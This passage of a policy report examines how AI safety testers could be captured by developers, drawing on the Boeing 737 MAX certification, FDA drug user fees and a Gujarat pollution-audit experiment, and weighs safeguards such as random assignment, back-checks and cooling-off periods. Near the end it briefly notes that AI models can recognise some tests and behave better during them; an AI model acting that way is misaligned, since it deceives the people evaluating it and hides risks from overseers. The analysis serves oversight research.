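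The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because they know their products best and the agency is short of staff. The manufacturer pays and supervises these employees. Until 2005 the FAA appointed many of them individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a new system, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work, and its managers passed information between them and the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems said that under the old one, these employees knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would.

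By the time of the crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

Some of that work concerned MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. In both crashes, a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

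The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions when Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA what they knew. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might require more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyers later said the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting record refers to a different description for outsiders. In 2016, another representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing decided that repeated activation broke no requirement, and the concern never reached the FAA.

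Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test, and no rule required it to do so.

Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous model. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

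FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of a rudder cable on the MAX. In a later FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited replied, so unhappy employees may have been overrepresented.

This evidence shows that Boeing benefited from lenient treatment, and it also records what Boeing wanted, what it withheld and when FAA managers took its side. That is close to what Carpenter and Moss require. But the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it does not show that Boeing caused all of the delegation. The FAA was short of engineers, and in 2012 Congress had told it to work with industry on improving certification. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary also reported that experts did not think certifying the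 MAX as a new plane would have made it safer.

The capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, meaning that the public was still better off with the regulation than without it. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so few people would have been safer without certification.

Legal penalties did little to counter Boeing's incentives. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion during the period when most of the violations occurred.

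The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) describes the bill that the committee considered after the report. Congress passed a version in December 2020 that gave the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer picks to represent the agency.

### Drug user fees and review deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does more of its own checking. Companies run the clinical trials, but FDA employees examine the results and decide whether a drug can be sold. In the 1980s and early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, and patients as well as companies complained about delays.

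In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics thought the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard applications to ten months and kept the six-month deadline for priority drugs. The FDA aimed to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

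A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not lose that money by rejecting the drug. The industry influences the agency collectively, mainly through the renewal of the fee programme, which expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, so it cannot easily let the programme lapse.

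In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected safety, using approval times for new drugs going back to 1950. After the deadlines took effect, the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious kind of warning.

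The FDA withdraws few drugs, so these estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials then disputed the data in the same journal and said the link was not statistically significant in their own records. The researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions.

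According to KFF Health News, drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs that received additional time. If the only reason were that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly.

The deadlines may still have benefited patients overall. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The fees are therefore weak evidence of capture, but they show that an industry can change how a regulator works by bargaining over its budget and timetable, without asking for leniency towards any particular product.

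### Where AI fails the conditions for drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a government veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, and the tests give officials grounds for using it. They then ask whether AI meets the conditions that make this work for drugs:

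| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A clear thing to approve** | A particular molecule | A model that its developer or users can modify after approval |
| **Measurable risks** | Known side effects, studied in large groups of patients | Rare or unforeseen harms with no agreed probabilities |
| **Visible tests** | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Tests that a company can run privately and may not document |
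| **Enforceable limits** | Insurers, doctors and pharmacies help to detect unapproved drugs | A developer might train a model secretly or abroad |

They consider measurement and enforcement the most serious problems. Poor measurement also makes capture easier. A company will struggle to persuade officials that nothing happened if 40 patients in a drug trial develop liver damage. But when a model sometimes gives alarming advice about viruses, officials have to judge how much it would help a real attacker, and the developer's experts may be more confident than anyone else involved.

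Model updates create another opportunity for capture. Models are easy to modify, so developers often update them after release, and officials must decide whether each change requires a new review. An official who wanted to favour a company could classify a major change as minor, much as Boeing preferred to describe MCAS as part of an older system.

Some features of AI make it suited to an approval system. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that governments could probably detect it through data centres, and there are few developers to watch. Companies that regularly release new products also have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. This incentive should be stronger in AI than in medicine, since a frontier developer may need several approvals a year.

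A regulator loses much of its leverage over a product after approving it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI tester that approved a model on condition that the developer fixed a flaw afterwards might face similar delays, unless it could hold up the developer's next model.

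Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval system for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could not veto most new medicines, and the present system took decades of scientific progress and several crises to develop. Europe once had laxer drug rules than the United States and later tightened them, so competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly from experience is dangerous if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

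### The EU's powers since August 2026

The EU combines parts of the second and third regimes. A general-purpose model does not need the AI Office's approval before release, but the office can now demand access to the model and order a recall. It can run its own evaluations to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). Mills, writing four weeks after these powers began, did not describe any use of them.

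The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Using the previous year's turnover greatly lowers the limit for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A full year at its 2026 third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. In the same quarter of 2025, its revenue was $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would limit the fine to about $170 million, less than a third of the cost of the 30-day delay. A developer might therefore prefer to pay the fine, and the power to order a withdrawal is probably the more serious threat.

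Companies object mainly to the cost and to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Mills reports a trade association's estimate that delayed launches cost the average European start-up €94,000 to €322,000 a year. The association is an interested party, and its estimate is a poor guide to the costs for frontier developers, which are far richer.

The secrecy problem may have a technical solution. In August, Google DeepMind and Singapore's AI safety institute tested a small Gemini model inside secure hardware that hid the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the testers. This would make it harder for a company to refuse access by citing trade secrets. But the pilot ran on Google's cloud, and both sides had to agree in advance on which results to release. A regulator that accepted those terms in a compulsory test would give the developer a veto over publication.

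### Which design differences matter most

The FAA and the FDA both had a veto, but they differed in who checked the evidence. Drug companies produce most of the data on their own drugs, and government employees review it. With the MAX, Boeing's own employees did much of the reviewing too. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the FDA's arrangement. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would not be the developer's employees, but they would resemble Boeing's reviewers if developers could choose and replace them.

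Too little funding could erase this difference. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act without raising CAISSI's budget, CAISSI's evaluators would have to rely on developers' own tests, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

The consequence of missing a deadline matters almost as much as the deadline's length. When the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, so a company that left the agency short of reviewers would delay its own products. Under OpenAI's June plan, a developer that did the same to its testers would get its model out sooner. A law that barred release until the testers decided would give developers a reason to support a larger testing budget, but it would also make each delay more expensive and so put more pressure on testers to approve.

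A second regulator can also expose the first one's leniency. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, which made the American position much harder to defend. The British institute could do the same for AI if it had independent access to models, but in September 2026 an American request was enough to interrupt its access.

The comparison with aircraft and drugs is least reliable when it comes to discovering mistakes. Two new Boeing planes crashed within five months, and investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Patients harmed by a dangerous drug show up in medical data. But if someone used an AI model to help build a weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was. AI models can also recognise some tests and behave better during them, which planes and drugs cannot do. An AI regulator could therefore be as lenient as the FAA was with Boeing and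 keep a clean record for much longer.

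## Safeguards against capture and how well they work

Safeguards against capture in AI testing must work before an accident exposes a lenient tester. Most proposed safeguards come from older fields such as accounting and pollution control, and each addresses only some of the ways a developer might influence a tester.

| Safeguard | Influence it targets | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment and payment of private testers | Rewards for lenient results | One field experiment, combined with other reforms | Power for whoever assigns the work |
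| Repeat tests by a second team | Hidden leniency | The same experiment | More work for scarce experts |
| Cooling-off periods and share bans | Future jobs and investments | Indirect | Fewer recruits |
| Rotation of testers | Friendship and shared outlook | Mixed | Lost familiarity with the developer |
| A compulsory levy | Pressure on the tester's budget | Experience of other regulators | Bargaining over the fee |
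| Publication | Private requests to soften findings | Little direct evidence | Risk to secrets |
| Public interest groups in negotiations | Officials hearing only from industry | Studies of workplace inspections | Delay and security risks |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

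Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two large cities and randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
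3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. These repeat readings were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory would look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

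The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than a better choice of auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

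The researchers estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They could not tell which reform had the largest effect because they introduced them together. They thought the reforms depended on each other, since auditors could pocket higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody checked their readings, and back-checks would do little if factories could still rehire lenient auditors. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors over a longer period.

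### What carries over to five developers

Developers do not hire or pay CAISSI or the British institute, so the first two reforms matter mainly for private verifiers, such as those in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. Even in a small market, random assignment would remove the reward for leniency, but it would do less to keep verifiers and developers from getting to know each other. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas perhaps three organisations might be qualified to test a model for biological weapons skills. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers. At that rate, with three verifiers, a developer would meet each one about twice a year.

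Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must spend a lot of time learning a client's business, as is the case with frontier AI. They also expect auditors in concentrated markets to protect their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without oversight by a regulator.

Back-checks could work for both public and private testers. If five developers each released six models a year, repeating one test in five would mean only six repeats a year. AI models are also easier to recheck than factories, whose emissions change from day to day, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model for the second team.

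The results would be harder to interpret, however, because two honest red teams may try different attacks, and one may find a flaw the other missed. A bonus for matching the second team's results could also encourage testers to copy each other's methods, including the blind spots.

Planting a known flaw would avoid some of these problems. Kalkar and colleagues recommend testing evaluators' skill as forensic laboratories do, with the tests hidden among ordinary cases if possible. An oversight body could train a secret weakness into a copy of a model and see whether the testers report it. This would measure competence well, but it would reveal favouritism only if the testers believed the model came from a developer they wanted to please, so that developer would have to help with the deception.

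The Gujarat results also suggest that honest testing changes a company's behaviour mainly when a regulator can punish the company for what the tests find, a power that the British institute lacks.

### Cooling-off periods and bans on holding shares

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing. Waiting before becoming an auditor gives old loyalties time to fade, and waiting before joining a developer delays any job that might reward leniency. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but to protect developers' trade secrets.

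A one-year wait before government testers can join a developer would probably reduce temptation only slightly, since a job that pays ten times as much is still attractive a year later. The wait would be more effective at making their inside knowledge outdated, because developers replace their models often.

The evidence on recruitment comes from other kinds of public work. The economist Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after states restricted what members could do after leaving office. The US National Institutes of Health, which employs thousands of medical researchers, is a closer comparison to AI testing. In 2005 it banned its staff from consulting for drug companies and restricted their shareholdings, then relaxed the share rules for most staff after protests. In a survey the next year, nearly 40% of its hands-on researchers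 said they were looking for other jobs, or considering it, because of the ethics rules. Many may have stayed, but AI testers have far more lucrative alternatives than most medical researchers.

Governments can reduce this cost by paying people while they wait. If ten staff left the British institute for developers each year and it paid each of them £145,000 to wait a year, it would spend £1.45 million, about 2% of its yearly budget. American law already lets many federal officials postpone the tax on shares and other investments that ethics rules force them to sell. This helps less with shares in a private company, which may be hard to sell.

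A narrower rule would exclude fewer people. Kalkar and colleagues describe one in AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of private evaluators. Under this rule, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. They could still evaluate its competitors, though the shares might give them a financial reason to be too harsh.

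### Rotation and the loss of familiarity

Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet their reports were still false. Rotating auditors did not change their incentives, because the next client would also pay for the report and want a favourable one.

Rotation should work better against friendship and shared outlook, particularly if the next tester belongs to a different organisation. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors did. The state supervisors may have been more lenient because they worried about harming the local economy, so this does not prove that banks had captured them. But rotation exposed a difference that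 nobody would have seen if each bank had only one supervisor.

CAISSI and Britain's AI Security Institute could alternate in a similar way. The British institute reports that an international network of testers has completed its first best-practice guidance, which should make evaluations by different countries easier to compare. Both institutes would need dependable access, which the British one lacked in September 2026.

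A drawback of rotation is that new testers have to learn how a developer works. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know a company's systems to investigate an incident faster. A testing body could keep some of this knowledge by staggering replacements. If a team of six replaced two members each year, everyone would serve for three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience with the developer.

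### Levies and appropriations

Congress funds CAISSI through appropriations. A developer that wanted weaker testing could lobby to keep this budget small, and a hostile president or Congress could cut it after an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy on developers would give the tester a steadier income. If five developers split the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed, each would pay about $17 million, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

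The levy would still give developers some influence if its renewal depended on their agreement, as the history of drug user fees suggests. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the levy with a permanent formula and forbidding the tester to negotiate its deadlines with developers. But a permanent levy would make it harder for legislators to discipline a tester that did its job badly.

Another option is to combine public and private funding. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other.

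Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money voluntarily, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the companies could still all stop contributing at once, and the forum is their own industry body.

Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of a compulsory fund for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the developers that paid into the fund nor the original evaluators could veto this work. Without such a reserve, repeat tests would be easy to cut when money was short.

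### AEF-1 and limits on one client's share of income

Private evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the AEF-1 standard, has published an account of how it complies. It sometimes lets companies cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses these payments and never accepts funding that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls its public report. Its rules on what developers may redact are much like those Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded evaluators.

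These rules mostly govern how an evaluator behaves once a company has hired it. Brundage and colleagues focus more on the hiring itself. Besides disclosure and cooling-off periods, they want standard contract terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Neither SecureBio's account nor Brundage and colleagues' summary of their safeguards mentions a limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants sets such limits for audit firms. A firm needs an outside review if a client of significant public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client.

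With only five developers, a strict 15% limit would be difficult to meet:

5 × 15% = 75%

An evaluator that worked for all five would still have to get at least a quarter of its income from elsewhere, such as governments, charities or smaller companies, and one that worked for only two would have to get 70% from elsewhere. The limit could therefore put some specialised evaluators out of business, or push them into selling other services to companies they do not evaluate. A central fund would make the limit less necessary.

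### Publishing results and developers' comments

Publishing findings makes it harder for a developer to get them softened in private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and publish enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that its findings aren't taken out of context.

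Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could dispute a finding, or fix the problem and ask for a new test, and any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record.

They also want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins and justify any later changes. This would help expose an evaluator that quietly dropped an awkward test.

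A duty to publish developers' comments would have to cover meetings and phone calls, or companies would stop putting sensitive requests in writing. Publication might make developers less frank about their models, and officials would have to remove trade secrets and dangerous details. Publishing the comments a few months after the report, when the technical information was less valuable, would reduce both problems.

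There is little direct evidence on how well publishing results would work in AI testing. The Gujarat auditors reported to the regulator, so the experiment did not test the effect of telling the public. A tester can publish results without revealing the tests. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores on others, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

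### A seat for public interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested a more ambitious remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They observed that a regulator and a company can both gain by cooperating, because the company fixes problems without a court case. But the trust that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. They therefore proposed adding a third party to the relationship, an arrangement they called "tripartism".

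Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group all the information available to the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. The group could then act itself if the regulator ignored a violation. To keep the group from being captured in turn, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

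Unions play a somewhat similar role in American workplaces, where a workers' representative can accompany a safety inspector. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories were more likely to be inspected than comparable non-union ones, and that inspectors examined them more closely and imposed higher penalties. But workers see the hazards in their factory every day, while an outside group would know little about an AI model unless someone gave it access.

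Full access would be dangerous in some cases. If testers found a way to make a model explain how to produce a deadly virus, they could not send the details to every member of a campaign group. The government could give security clearance to a few of the group's experts, but those experts might be unable to tell other members why they had objected to a release. Rival groups would also struggle to judge how well the experts were doing their job, so the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on would be much weaker.

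Many negotiations do not involve such secrets. A public interest group could participate fully in discussions of how much risk is acceptable, how long a review should last and what penalties a developer should face. It could also help decide what must stay secret. SecureBio already consults representatives of civil society, universities and governments on some of these decisions.

### When safeguards conflict

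Strict exclusions can leave a testing body with too few experts. Suppose 100 people are qualified to test frontier models, and 40 of them have recently worked for one of the five developers. A ban on all 40 would leave 60. If the 40 came equally from the five companies, a rule that only barred people from testing their former employer's models would leave 92 for each test. The narrower rule does not address favours to a possible future employer, so back-checks would also be needed. But back-checks require a second team of experts, which is another reason not to exclude too many people.

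Secrecy creates a similar conflict. British testers' anonymity discourages them from doing favours for companies that might later hire them, but it also hides any favours they do. A confidential register of who worked on each test, open to an independent inspector, would keep most of the protection while allowing the inspector to check for favours.

Even perfect rules on financial conflicts would do little to prevent cultural capture. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Hiring people from outside the developers' social circle would help, but at first they would know less about the models and might rely more on the developers' explanations.

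Safeguards that are each reasonable can be too burdensome together. If testers had to wait a year after leaving a developer before joining the testing body, and another year before returning, two years of public service would take four years out of an industry career. The testing body might attract better people by hiring them immediately and instead keeping them away from their former employer's models for the first year and having a second team repeat some of their work.
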